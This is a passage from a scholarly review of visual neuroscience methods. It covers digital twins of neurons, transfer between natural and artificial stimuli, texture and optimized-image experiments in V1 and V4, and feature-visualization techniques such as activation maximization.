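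The model predicted orientation tuning well, but for most of the complex cells, its predictions of responses to natural images fell far below the noise ceiling. A tuning curve is much easier to predict than the response to each of many photographs, because it has few points and a simple shape.

### Networks fitted to natural scenes

The models described so far had only a few stages, which researchers chose in advance. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also fitted deep networks directly to neural recordings. All the recorded neurons share the network's early layers, and the last layer combines the outputs of those layers differently for each neuron. These networks can learn nonlinearities that nobody specified. They can also fit patterns peculiar to their training stimuli far more easily than the earlier models can, so testing them on a new kind of stimulus is especially informative.

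Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, fitted a three-layer network to the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes. Its predictions for natural scenes came close to the noise ceiling. Although trained only on natural scenes, the network also reproduced a range of effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, involving adaptation, the encoding of motion and responses to violated expectations. In one such effect, a cell fires when a flash is missing from a regular series, and a film of nature is unlikely to contain that exact series. The group had already presented this line of work in a conference poster, *Deep learning models reveal diverse computations in the retina under natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2018).

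The researchers had not fitted the network to interneurons, the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells, but its internal units correlated highly with interneurons recorded in separate experiments. This makes it less likely that the network predicted the right responses through a mechanism entirely different from the retina's.

Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to the visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. A foundation model is a network that learns from a large body of data and can then be adapted to new uses. This one learned from the responses of several mice to natural videos. With a little more training, it could predict responses in new mice. It also predicted responses to new kinds of stimulus, including noise patterns and dots moving in a common direction. The visual cortex is harder to model than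 the salamander retina because cortical responses are more variable and depend on what the animal is doing.

In the most recent example, *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026), Qiu, Schmors and colleagues recorded from retinal boutons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps mice escape predators and catch prey. Boutons are the swellings through which axons pass on their signals. The team trained a digital twin, a network model of the recorded neurons, on natural films alone, using data from 17,272 boutons in three awake mice. The network also received each mouse's pupil size and running speed.

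On new films, the twin's predictions had a median correlation of 0.500 with the response to a single showing and 0.761 with the average response to 20 showings. If a bouton had both scores, its noise would have about one and a half times the variance of the predictable part, as in the imaginary neuron above, and the twin would capture about 62 per cent of the explainable variance. This conversion is rough because the two medians may come from different boutons, and pupil size and running speed may help predict single responses.

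Qiu and colleagues then tested the twin on two standard laboratory stimuli that it had not been fitted to. One was a chirp, which lights up the whole screen and then flickers at changing speed and contrast, and the other was a bright bar that moves in eight directions. The twin predicted the responses to both accurately, and the preferred directions calculated from its predictions closely matched the recorded ones. The researchers cite similar results for a network that Höfling and colleagues fitted to the retina.

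These tests did measure transfer, but they were fairly easy. The chirp has no spatial detail, so it can't reveal errors in how the twin handles fine patterns. The two stimuli also evoked more reliable responses than the films did. A separate classifier used the weights that the twin assigned to each bouton to identify the bouton's response type, with a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent, where chance was 5 per cent. The types had come from responses to chirps and bars, so films clearly contain much of the same information. This result is easy to overrate, however, because the classifier learned from examples labelled with the correct types, and the twin would not have produced those types by itself.

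Qiu and colleagues also used the twin to predict responses to a dark shape that grows as if it were approaching the mouse. A few response types peaked when the shape filled a fixed angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, a sign of collision detection. Nobody had yet recorded responses to these shapes to check the prediction, which Qiu and colleagues describe as a way of generating hypotheses. The approaching shape would be a better test of whether the twin can replace an experiment than the chirps and bars, which tested it on familiar properties of retinal cells.

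Networks fitted to films have transferred to artificial stimuli several times. This alone does not show that natural stimuli are better for training, because a flexible network trained on enough artificial patterns might transfer equally well in the other direction. Sinz, Ecker and colleagues (2018) tested both directions with the same kind of network for mouse V1 in *Stimulus domain transfer in recurrent models for large scale cortical population prediction on video*. A network trained on natural stimuli correctly predicted the neurons' orientation tuning for artificial noise. When the researchers then retrained only its last layer, it predicted responses to both films and noise well. But retraining the last layer of a network trained on noise was not enough for it to predict responses to films well.

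This is the most direct evidence for training models on natural stimuli. The network learned features from films that were also useful for noise, but training on noise did not teach it all the features it needed for films. The noise covered a limited band of frequencies, though, so the result does not rule out that a richer set of artificial stimuli could work. The result also doesn't help a physiologist who has ten minutes with one cell and so can't fit a large network.

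### Where transfer fails

Most networks that researchers compare with primate visual cortex were trained to recognize objects in photographs, not on neural recordings. Researchers then fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's responses. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested such models on synthetic images that were out of distribution, meaning unlike the images used for training or fitting.

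The models predicted responses to everyday objects better than responses to synthetic images. Ren and Bashivan examined several standard tests of how well networks recognize objects in unusual pictures. Contrary to their expectation, none of these tests predicted how well a network would match neurons' responses to synthetic images. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image designed to cause errors, often transferred much better, but the degree of resistance did not predict how well they transferred.

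Gifford and colleagues (2025) report related evidence from people in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*. Eight volunteers who had already viewed thousands of natural scenes in a brain scanner returned to view 284 controlled synthetic images. The researchers tested models fitted to the earlier recordings on the new ones. Networks trained without labels explained brain responses to the synthetic images better than networks trained on a labelled task, a difference that had not appeared with the natural scenes.

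Designed images thus distinguished between models that natural images could not, just as contrast masking distinguished between two versions of Martinez-Garcia and colleagues' model of human vision. A high score on new photographs is an incomplete test because they share the correlations of the photographs used for fitting. The result doesn't show that synthetic images would be better for fitting.

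These failures are compatible with the successes in mice and salamanders, because the networks learned from different data, the recordings come from different parts of the visual system, and "artificial" stimuli range from a flickering screen to elaborate synthetic images. Images optimized with a digital twin are an even harder test, because optimization can produce images very unlike any in the training set. Researchers have to establish transfer separately for each model and each new kind of stimulus.

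### The dispute over prediction scores

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023) make a broader objection to the claim that networks trained to recognize objects are the best models of human vision. Much of the support for this claim is that the networks score well at predicting human errors and brain activity, usually for large sets of images not designed to test a hypothesis. Bowers and colleagues argue that such scores don't show which image features produce the good predictions.

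Suppose a neuron responds only to shape and a model uses only colour. If shape and colour have a correlation of 0.9 in a set of photographs, the model explains 81 per cent of the variance in the neuron's responses to them, but none in an experiment that shows every shape in every colour equally often. Adding more photographs of the same kind would only make the estimate of 81 per cent more precise. Rust and Movshon made the same complaint about photographs, but their concern was inferring which features drive a neuron, not ranking models.

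Networks sometimes rely on the wrong feature. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually named the shape, while standard networks tended to name the texture. Ordinary photographs rarely separate shape from texture. Bowers and colleagues go further, saying that deep networks explain almost no results from psychological research. They want modellers to stop competing over prediction scores and concentrate on experiments that change one factor at a time to test a hypothesis.

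The journal published replies alongside the article. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues complain that Bowers and colleagues criticize the leading models without offering a better one. They argue that building a separate model for each laboratory effect would fragment the field. They prefer a public set of tests that can be run on any model that processes images, and they were adding new comparisons with human behaviour to their own set, Brain-Score. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, Love and Mok warn against judging toy models by a checklist of laboratory findings, and say that a model of object recognition should first be able to recognize objects.

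Other replies are more conciliatory. Golan and colleagues, who also see weaknesses in both kinds of experiment, want a model to account for both natural conditions and designed experiments. A network can make a prediction for any image, so researchers can test it on both. Golan and colleagues regard the failures of particular networks as a normal source of progress. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, say that models should both explain and predict. They add that networks change quickly, so current limitations are often soon overcome. Geirhos had led the work on texture, so he was well aware of the problem.

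In their response, Bowers and colleagues accept that deep networks will have an important role in models of human vision and note wide agreement that psychological findings should help improve them. They still disagree with their critics about what models are for and how to judge their resemblance to people.

Bowers and colleagues are right that a score on natural images can't replace a controlled experiment. The shape and colour example establishes this, and the tests on synthetic images show that the problem arises in practice. Prediction can still be the right goal, because a controlled experiment also produces responses for a model to predict, and researchers can include it in a public set of tests, as DiCarlo and colleagues propose. Its results must then be visible separately from the average score, because a model could fail every designed comparison and still rank highly if most of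 the data came from photographs.

The retinal network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because after training on natural scenes it passed several tests of the kind that Bowers and colleagues demand. But it was a small network fitted to recorded cells, and the effects it was tested on came from physiology, so its success does not address their criticism of networks trained to name objects and then used as models of human perception.

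## Constructed stimuli between the two: textures, designed noise and optimized images

Some of the most informative stimuli so far were constructed images that fall between photographs and simple patterns. Felsen and colleagues traced a response to the phases of natural images by combining those phases with random power, and Gifford and colleagues used synthetic images to distinguish models that natural scenes could not. In *Model-optimized stimuli*, Broderick and Feather (2025) argue for more such experiments. They say that models built from simple patterns may not work in natural surroundings, and that experiments that rely on photographs often have no clear hypothesis. With a constructed image, an experimenter can keep some of the complexity of a photograph and still decide what the experiment tests.

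### Natural images as products of physical laws

Victor goes further and argues that the gap between natural and artificial stimuli looks large mainly because natural images are poorly understood. Proponents of each kind want to characterize a system over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that engage its normal mechanisms. Gratings and noise are convenient because their mathematical properties are explicit. Lawful processes also constrain the statistics of photographs, but most of these constraints are still unknown.

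He illustrates this with a thought experiment. A vision scientist who knows about polynomials but has never heard of sines and cosines must describe a film of a weight bouncing on a spring. If *x* is the weight's displacement, *v* its velocity and *ω* a constant set by the spring and the weight, physics gives

acceleration = −*ω*²*x*

The scientist can calculate the motion numerically, but the result is an awkward list of numbers, whereas the equation itself shows that the motion repeats. The quantity *v*² + *ω*²*x*² never changes, because its rate of change is 2*v* × (−*ω*²*x*) + 2*ω*²*x* × *v* = 0. A point plotted at (*ωx*, *v*) therefore stays on a circle. It also moves at constant speed, so it returns to its starting place every 2π/*ω* seconds. Sines and cosines describe this motion, and properties such as this one make them useful in the laboratory.

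Victor hopes that the study of natural images will take the same course. His best example is the argument that derives their 1/*f*² spectrum from a walk into a landscape. A similar argument gives 1/*f*³ for mammograms and other images of partly transparent volumes. In three dimensions, the number of components at frequency *f* grows as *f*², so power must fall as 1/*f*³ if each doubling of scale is to contain the same total power. Summing the material along the line of sight doesn't change the exponent.

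These examples are far from a theory of natural images. Victor acknowledges that the spectrum alone does not make an image look natural. He cites a finding that as few as 16 variables can capture a wide range of naturalistic textures, but a texture is much more uniform than a scene. He also admits that it is risky to predict an insight without showing how to reach it.

A complete theory would explain why the features of a scene appear together, but physiologists would still need images that separate them, as Rust and Movshon argued. Photographs would therefore remain less useful than gratings for some purposes. If Victor is right, the theory's main practical benefit will probably be improvements in constructed stimuli.

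Victor's laboratory makes textures whose properties follow from the rule that generates them. For example, a rule might require every 2 × 2 block of black and white squares to contain an even number of white ones. Coin tosses set the colors of the top row and left column, and the rule then determines the remaining squares. Any two squares are still independent, so the spectrum is as flat as that of white noise, but people can see blocky structure in the pattern. These textures are as random as the rule allows, so if a neuron responds differently to one of them than to plain noise, the rule must be the reason.

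### Textures with matched statistics

Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) devised a procedure that copies the statistics of a photographed texture, such as bark or pebbles. It first measures the photograph with filters like those of V1, at several positions, orientations and scales. Some filters are linear, like simple cells, and others compute energy, like complex cells. The procedure records each filter's average output, the correlations between the outputs of different filters, and a few properties of the brightness distribution. It then adjusts an image of random noise step by step until the image has the same statistics as the photograph. Starting from different noise gives a different image with the same statistics.

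The correlations between filters capture structure that the power spectrum misses. Suppose a coarse filter and a fine one both have energies of 4, 0, 4 and 0 at four positions. Each has an average of 2, and the average of their products is 8. If the coarse filter's energies change to 0, 4, 0 and 4, both averages stay at 2, but the average product falls to 0. A sharp edge excites coarse and fine filters in the same place, so an image with many edges has a high average product.

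In an experiment published in 2013 and cited by Victor, a team led by Simoncelli and Movshon used these textures to study V2. V2 is the second-largest area of the primate visual cortex, after V1, and depends on input from V1, but its function was poorly understood. Gratings, angles and curves had evoked largely similar responses in V1 and V2. Studies comparing photographs with scrambled versions had not reported a difference between the two areas either.

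The experimenters chose 15 photographs of textures. For each one they synthesized 15 naturalistic textures and 15 noise images that had the same spectrum but lacked the correlations between filters. They showed every image 20 times, for a tenth of a second each with a blank of the same length in between, which took half an hour. They recorded 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2 from 13 anaesthetized macaques, and calculated for each neuron

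(response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

A neuron that fires twice as much to the textures has an index of 0.33. The average index was near zero in V1 for most of the response and clearly positive in V2. In V2, 63 per cent of the neurons responded significantly more to the textures, compared with 15 per cent in V1. The larger receptive fields of V2 neurons did not explain the difference between the areas, which shrank by only 9 per cent when the experimenters compared neurons with receptive fields of similar size.

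They then asked people to pick the odd one out of three images, some with the correlations and some without. The textures that people most easily distinguished from noise also tended to increase V2 neurons' responses the most, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation for V1 was 0.21, which was not significant.

To find out which statistics mattered, the experimenters ran the test online with nearly 500 textures. The statistics accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in how easily people saw the difference. Correlations between energies at different scales contributed most, ahead of correlations across positions and orientations. Physiologists studying V2 had mostly examined combinations of orientations, such as angles, and had largely neglected correlations across scales. The conclusion that V2 neurons also rely mainly on these correlations is an inference from human perception, since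 the experimenters could not show 500 textures to each neuron.

*Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* replicates the difference between V1 and V2 but makes the link with perception less clear. The correlation between neuronal activity and the monkeys' choices varied across animals and tasks, and was unrelated to how sensitive the neurons were. The difference between V1 and V2 is therefore better established than any account of how the animal uses these neurons.

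The experiment supports the middle position because it needed both traditions to succeed. The photographs supplied statistics that nobody would have guessed, and the matched noise isolated their effect. But the procedure averages these statistics over the whole image, so it reproduces bark much better than a face, whose parts have to be in particular places. In humans, the difference between responses to textures and noise was also smaller in areas that respond to objects than in V2. Textures are therefore less promising for studying those areas.

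### Designed noise

Physiologists often need to describe many neurons quickly, but white noise drives many cortical neurons weakly. *Mapping the visual cortex with Zebra noise and wavelets* introduces a moving pattern of sharp-edged stripes for this purpose. In the visual cortex of mice, the pattern evoked strong responses that were more repeatable than responses to traditional stimuli. The sharp edges may partly explain this, given Felsen and colleagues' results with natural phases.

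The researchers analysed the responses with a model based on wavelets, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. Each wavelet has a specific position, orientation, size, spatial frequency and motion, so fitting the model to a neuron's responses estimates its preferences for all of these together. Five minutes of zebra noise, shown three times, were enough to characterize thousands of neurons. The gratings described at the beginning took half an hour and varied only in direction and temporal frequency.

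The 15 minutes are not much shorter than the 17 minutes of natural film that Sharpee describes as typical for one neuron. A film can also stimulate thousands of neurons at once, so the number of neurons doesn't make zebra noise more efficient than film either. Zebra noise has the advantage of giving strong responses and a description in familiar terms, such as orientation and size. These terms are also a limitation, because the model will assign a best orientation and size even to a neuron that prefers corners.

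*Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* uses flow patterns as another compromise. These patterns are made of dots or short line segments that drift together, and they imitate some features of natural scenes. Earlier work had shown that they engage nonlinearities in V1 that responses to gratings do not predict. Experiments with gratings had suggested that few neurons in mouse V1 respond to detail finer than half a cycle per degree, which is hard to reconcile with how well mice catch prey.

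### Images optimized for living neurons

Textures and zebra noise still require an experimenter to decide which features to include. This is difficult in areas where even strong responses are hard to explain. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a neuron that might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, which have no object in common that a person would name. An optimized image can show a feature that drives a neuron without anyone guessing it first.

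Researchers have produced such images in two ways. They can optimize an image for a digital twin and then show the result to the animal, or they can skip the twin and guide the search with a living neuron's responses. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes the second method, in which a network generates images and a genetic algorithm uses the neuron's responses to choose the next ones.

Three groups tested optimized images in living animals in 2019. Walker and colleagues used digital twins of mouse V1 to create images that drove neurons better than control stimuli did. These images differed strikingly from the localized stripes that textbooks describe as ideal for V1. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's images drove neurons in macaque V4 beyond the range of activity seen with natural images. Ponce and colleagues guided an image generator with the responses of living neurons in macaque inferotemporal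 cortex, a later visual area important for recognizing objects. Victor was referring to results like these in stating that optimized images drive neurons deep in the visual system better than photographs do.

Parametric stimuli suit monkey V1 better than the mouse results might suggest. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke and colleagues optimized images for digital twins of macaque V1 neurons, and the images consistently showed oriented edges and grating-like patterns. The search could have produced almost any pattern, but it produced the kind of stimulus physiologists had used for decades. The images optimized for V4 had curved contours, textured surfaces, particular colour combinations and even eye-like shapes, which would be much harder to find by varying a grating.

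Stronger responses can also help with fitting models. At Broderick and Feather's symposium, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce reported that randomly selected natural images often fail to reveal a neuron's full range of responses, particularly in higher areas. A wider range raises the noise ceiling because random variation makes up a smaller share of the total. Wang and Ponce found that models fitted to images collected during optimization could predict graded responses to new generated images. Scores were often lower with natural images, which produced a narrower range of responses. The higher noise ceiling may explain part of this difference, so the difference doesn't show that optimized images give a better account of natural vision.

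### Exciting and suppressing features

Researchers usually search for the image that excites a neuron most. Franke and colleagues also searched for the image that suppresses it most, and found that many neurons have separate exciting and suppressing features. For example, such a neuron might fire at 20 spikes per second in response to a grey screen, 50 to a curved contour and 5 to a certain texture. An experimenter who measured only its preference for the contour would miss its selective suppression by the texture. A neuron that barely fires at rest can't show such suppression in its firing rate, because the rate can't go below zero.

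The researchers recorded from V1 and V4 in three macaques, showing between 7,500 and 15,000 different natural images in each session. They set all the images that they synthesized or screened with the digital twins to the same contrast. The images that suppressed a neuron were about as similar to one another as the images that excited it. Classical models of V1 did not reproduce this result. For an idealized simple cell, the least effective images were phase-shifted versions of the preferred pattern, and for an idealized complex cell, the least effective images had nothing obvious in common.

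Franke and colleagues measured how much the two features explained in V4 by placing 200,000 images on a map according to their similarity to each neuron's most and least activating images. For neurons with graded activity, position on the map explained 23 per cent of the variance in the twins' responses, compared with 4 per cent when randomly chosen images defined the map. For neurons that responded strongly to only a few images, the suppressing feature added almost nothing. The two features are therefore a useful summary of many neurons, but they leave out most of the variation in the twins' responses.

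Earlier experiments in living mice and monkeys had confirmed that images optimized to excite neurons do so, but hardly anyone had tested images optimized to suppress them. Franke and colleagues tested suppression using photographs that the animals had already seen. In neurons with graded activity, the recorded response to the photograph that the twin ranked lowest was usually below the resting rate. This confirms that ordinary photographs can suppress these neurons and that the twins can predict which photographs will, but it doesn't confirm that the more extreme images the twins produced would also suppress them.

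### Surrounds that continue the centre

Optimized images have also qualified a conclusion drawn from gratings. In grating experiments, a surround with the same orientation as the centre suppresses V1 neurons more than a surround at right angles to it, which suggests that a neuron should respond less when the surround continues the pattern in its receptive field.

Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues, in *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex*, found almost the reverse for naturalistic surrounds. They trained networks to predict the responses of mouse V1 neurons to natural images, then kept each neuron's optimal image in the centre and synthesized surrounds that should increase or decrease its response. Surrounds that increased the response looked like natural continuations of the centre, while those that decreased it differed from what would be expected from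 natural image statistics. Experiments in living mice confirmed the predicted effects, and the same approach gave similar results for macaque V1.

Fu and colleagues' models also predicted responses to classical gratings accurately, so the new finding doesn't contradict the old measurements. A rule about gratings doesn't necessarily apply to every surround that continues a centre, because a regular grating is only one kind of continuation, and perhaps an unusual one in nature. The researchers propose that a neuron's firing reflects how probable the combination of centre and surround is. It would have been hard to reach this idea with gratings alone, because they include so few of the possible combinations. Of the experiments with optimized images, this one is perhaps the clearest example of why it helps to combine stimuli, since the researchers used natural images to train the models, optimized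 images to find the effect, and gratings to connect it with earlier work.

### Describing neurons in words

An optimized image shows what drives a neuron, but someone has to interpret the image. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated the interpretation for 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. They used a digital twin of each neuron to rank 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, then kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses. For neurons with graded activity, they also kept the 15 with the lowest.

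Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both images and language, wrote a detailed caption for every selected photograph. To check the captions, the researchers used another program, Imagen 4.0, to generate new pictures from them. The new pictures resembled the originals more than they resembled randomly chosen photographs. Gemini then read each set of 15 captions and wrote a short hypothesis about the features they shared. The researchers instructed it to give visual descriptions, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight, instead of object names such as "eye".

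To test each hypothesis, Gemini turned it into several prompts, Imagen generated images from them, and the twin predicted the neuron's response. Since the hypotheses were often vague about where a feature should appear, a computer also rotated, resized and shifted each image to find the most effective arrangement. Random photographs went through the same adjustments as a control. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the best image reached the most extreme 5 or 1 per cent of predicted responses to natural images.

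| Neurons and goal | Extreme 5%: from hypothesis | Extreme 5%: random | Extreme 1%: from hypothesis | Extreme 1%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppress | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, excite | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppress | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

Adjusting the position and size of random photographs was not enough, so the hypotheses must have contained real information about the twins' preferences. They also recovered known properties, including orientation, spatial frequency and contrast for V1, and combinations of shape, colour and texture for V4. Lad and colleagues say that the descriptions reveal no fundamentally new kind of tuning, but they regard the V1 results as a check on the method before researchers apply it to less familiar areas.

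Language worked less well for suppression in V1, possibly because many different patterns suppress a V1 neuron and a single description can't cover them. Words, or the programs that turn them into pictures, may also be too imprecise about orientation and spatial frequency.

The researchers also tested whether neurons with similar preferences received similar descriptions. They measured the similarity between every pair of neurons from their activity and again from the text of their hypotheses, then correlated the two measures. The correlation was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. Replacing the text with the twins' responses to the generated pictures raised it to 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1. The descriptions therefore preserve some of the relationships between neurons but lose many of them.

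The high percentages in the table are also easy to overrate. An image in the top 5 per cent need only match the 60,000th best of 1.2 million photographs, while the 15 that inspired the hypothesis were the 15 best. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may fall short of those 15. They also included only neurons that the twins predicted well, which in V4 was 52 per cent of those recorded, so the exciting descriptions passed the 5 per cent test for about half of all the V4 neurons recorded.

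The main limitation is that no monkey saw the generated pictures. The same twin that selected the photographs also scored the pictures made from their descriptions. If the twin wrongly predicted that a neuron responds to glossy spheres, Gemini could describe glossy spheres, Imagen could draw them, and the twin would again predict a strong response. The results are good evidence that short descriptions can capture much of what makes these twins predict strong responses. Whether they describe the neurons equally well depends on how accurately the twins predict responses to generated pictures. Lad and colleagues call direct tests in animals an essential next step.

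### Biases of the model and the generator

When images are optimized using a digital twin, the optimizer may exploit the twin's mistakes because it looks for extreme predictions. An image generator adds its own bias because it produces some kinds of image more readily than others. In Lad and colleagues' study, every stage depended on similar data. They screened ImageNet photographs, the network behind the V4 twins had been trained on photographs, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlapped heavily with ImageNet. The random photographs used as a control had to pass through the same twins, so a general preference for such images can't explain the results. But the control can't show that the descriptions would hold for drawings, scientific images or other pictures unlike those in ImageNet.

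Experiments with artificial networks give reason to take the first bias seriously. Jenelle Feather and her colleagues made model metamers, images that produce the same activity in one stage of a network as a natural image does. People often could not recognize metamers made for the late stages of leading vision networks at all. The metamers that people could recognize also tended to be recognizable to other networks, which suggests that many of the unrecognizable ones reflected peculiarities of a single network. Franke and colleagues guarded against this by testing their images on separately trained models. For V4 they used a different type of network, and the images still ranked near the extremes. However, two networks trained on the same recordings could share an error, so this is weaker evidence than a recording from an animal.

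Tests in living animals are the best answer to the objection. If a neuron fires more to an optimized image than to any photograph shown, the effect can't be a mistake in the twin. The results in mouse V1 and macaque V4 are therefore strong evidence for optimized images, as are Fu and colleagues' tests with surrounds. XDream avoids the objection because it uses the living neuron's responses, rather than a twin's predictions, to guide the search.

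The generator's bias can remain despite these tests. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes a generator, used with macaque neurons, that had learned to reconstruct images from the internal activity of a network that classifies photographs. It can produce a huge variety of contours, spots, colours and textures. Its images need not look like any particular object, but many resemble objects or their parts.

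Suppose a neuron responds to a dark disc with a bright spot, and an image generator can produce this combination only as part of an eye. The most effective images will all contain eyes, with lids and skin. The neuron will respond strongly to them, and an experimenter may conclude that it detects eyes. Wang and Ponce found a bias of this kind when they compared generators. Advanced generators, whose images had more natural statistics, helped models generalize, but the features inferred from those models were more complex than the ones the neurons really respond to. Simpler generators yielded simpler features that were easier to interpret.

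Repeating the search with a different generator would help expose the error, but the most direct test is to show the disc and spot without the rest of the eye. This test applies the classical method that Rust and Movshon defend to a hypothesis that came from an optimized image.

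## Dataset examples and optimized images: the methods and the case for each

Researchers who interpret artificial networks can compute both a unit's activation for an image and its gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Dataset search requires only the activations, while activation maximization also uses the gradient. To get a gradient, a physiologist first has to build a digital twin.

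### Collecting exemplars

To find dataset examples for a unit, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each one and displays the few that activate it most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes looking at the top nine as common practice.

A channel has an activation at every position in the image, so the researcher must reduce its activation map to a single number before ranking images, and the choice of method can change the ranking. Suppose the map has 49 positions. A small object that produces an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere has an average of about 0.2, while a faint texture that produces 1 everywhere has an average of 1. Ranking by the average puts the texture first, while ranking by the maximum puts the object first. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and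 Fischer, 2025) crops training images into patches, ranks the patches by average activation and keeps at most one from each image. Other researchers show whole photographs with a heatmap of where the unit was active.

In recent work the unit is often a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. These features tend to be more uniform than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, like the GoogLeNet unit for cats, foxes and cars. Researchers collect exemplars for these features in the same way.

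### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximization. The search usually starts from random noise and repeats one step:

**x**ₜ₊₁ = **x**ₜ + *ε* × ∂*a*/∂**x**

Here **x**ₜ is the image after *t* steps, ∂*a*/∂**x** is the gradient of the activation at that image, and *ε* sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed.

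The imaginary cell from the beginning has weights of −1, +2 and −1 in each of three rows. Whenever the cell is active, its gradient is proportional to its filter, so each step brightens the middle column and darkens the outer two. When the cell is silent, the gradient is zero and the search makes no progress. If brightness must stay between −1 and 1, the search ends with a white line between two black ones. The weighted sum is then 3 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 12, which gives 120 spikes per second, compared with 60 for the white line on grey.

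A unit deep in a network has a different gradient at every image, so the computer recalculates it at each step. Different starting images can in principle lead to different peaks, but Nguyen and colleagues report that they often lead to similar images. Researchers who want variety therefore have to optimize for it explicitly, as in the dog-fur example.

The same procedure works for a whole layer or for one of the network's output classes. For a class, the researcher can maximize either its raw score or its probability, which is computed from the scores of all the classes. If only two classes matter, hartebeest and impala, and both have a score of 5, the probability of hartebeest is 50 per cent. Lowering the impala score to 1 raises that probability to 98 per cent without making the image any more like a hartebeest. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from maximizing the raw score.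 But Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximizing the hartebeest score is likely to activate the impala unit strongly too, because the animals look alike. Raw scores are therefore better for finding what drives a unit, and probabilities are better for finding what distinguishes it from the others.

Without constraints, the search usually produces an image full of fine noise. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a network classifies as a bell pepper, although nobody would recognize it as anything. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise to the operations that shrink the maps between layers, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The search still succeeds in activating the unit, but photographs don't contain such patterns, so the image is weak evidence of how the unit responds to photographs.

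### What the constraints add

Researchers therefore restrict the search. One way is to subtract a penalty, so that the optimized image is the one with the highest value of

*a*(**x**) − *λR*(**x**)

where *R* measures some undesirable property of the image and *λ* sets how much it counts. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of eight pixels, a single edge between black (0) and white (1) has a total variation of 1, and alternating black and white pixels have a total variation of 7. The penalty suppresses noise, but it can also hide a real preference. If a unit's activation is 10 for the fine stripes and 5 for the edge, and *λ* is 1, the stripes score 10 − 7 = 3 and the edge scores 5 − 1 = 4. The optimized image will show an edge, although the unit prefers stripes. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect.

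A second constraint is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. The search then maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions. Suppose one-pixel stripes give an activation of 10 in one position and 0 when they move sideways by a pixel, while a broad pattern gives 8 in both positions. The stripes average 5, so the broad pattern scores higher. The constraint removes noise that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. But it also assumes that the unit tolerates small movements, so the resulting image will be misleading for a unit that depends on exact position.

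The third method adjusts the strength of each spatial frequency in the image rather than individual pixels, after scaling the frequencies to match their strength in natural images. Amplitude in natural images falls roughly as 1/*f*, where *f* is the spatial frequency, and plain gradient ascent applies the scaling twice, once to the gradient and once to the resulting change in the image. A component with 16 cycles across the image therefore changes 1/256 as much as a component with one cycle if the activation is equally sensitive to both. In principle the scaling affects only which peak of activation the search reaches, not where the peaks are, but researchers stop before the search has finished, so the image keeps a bias towards coarse structure. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method is only faster or also acts as a constraint.

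Its own images combine this representation with random changes. At each of the 2,560 steps in a search, the computer randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

This recipe worked on GoogLeNet but not on larger, more recent networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the images it produced for a vision transformer had far more power at high frequencies than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every frequency at its average in a set of natural images and adjusts only the phases, which contain the information about edges, as Felsen and colleagues' hybrid images showed. MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise to it during the search.

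In one test, MACO's images were closer to photographs than those of the 2017 recipe and had a higher average class score, about 5 compared with 3. Removing the random crops raised MACO's score to about 8, and removing the noise as well raised it to nearly 12, but the images became less natural. Fixing the spectrum also rules out some images in advance. MACO can't produce a plain blue field, even for a unit that responds best to one, because every MACO image contains as much fine detail as an average photograph. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to expose a misleading cue the network has learned.

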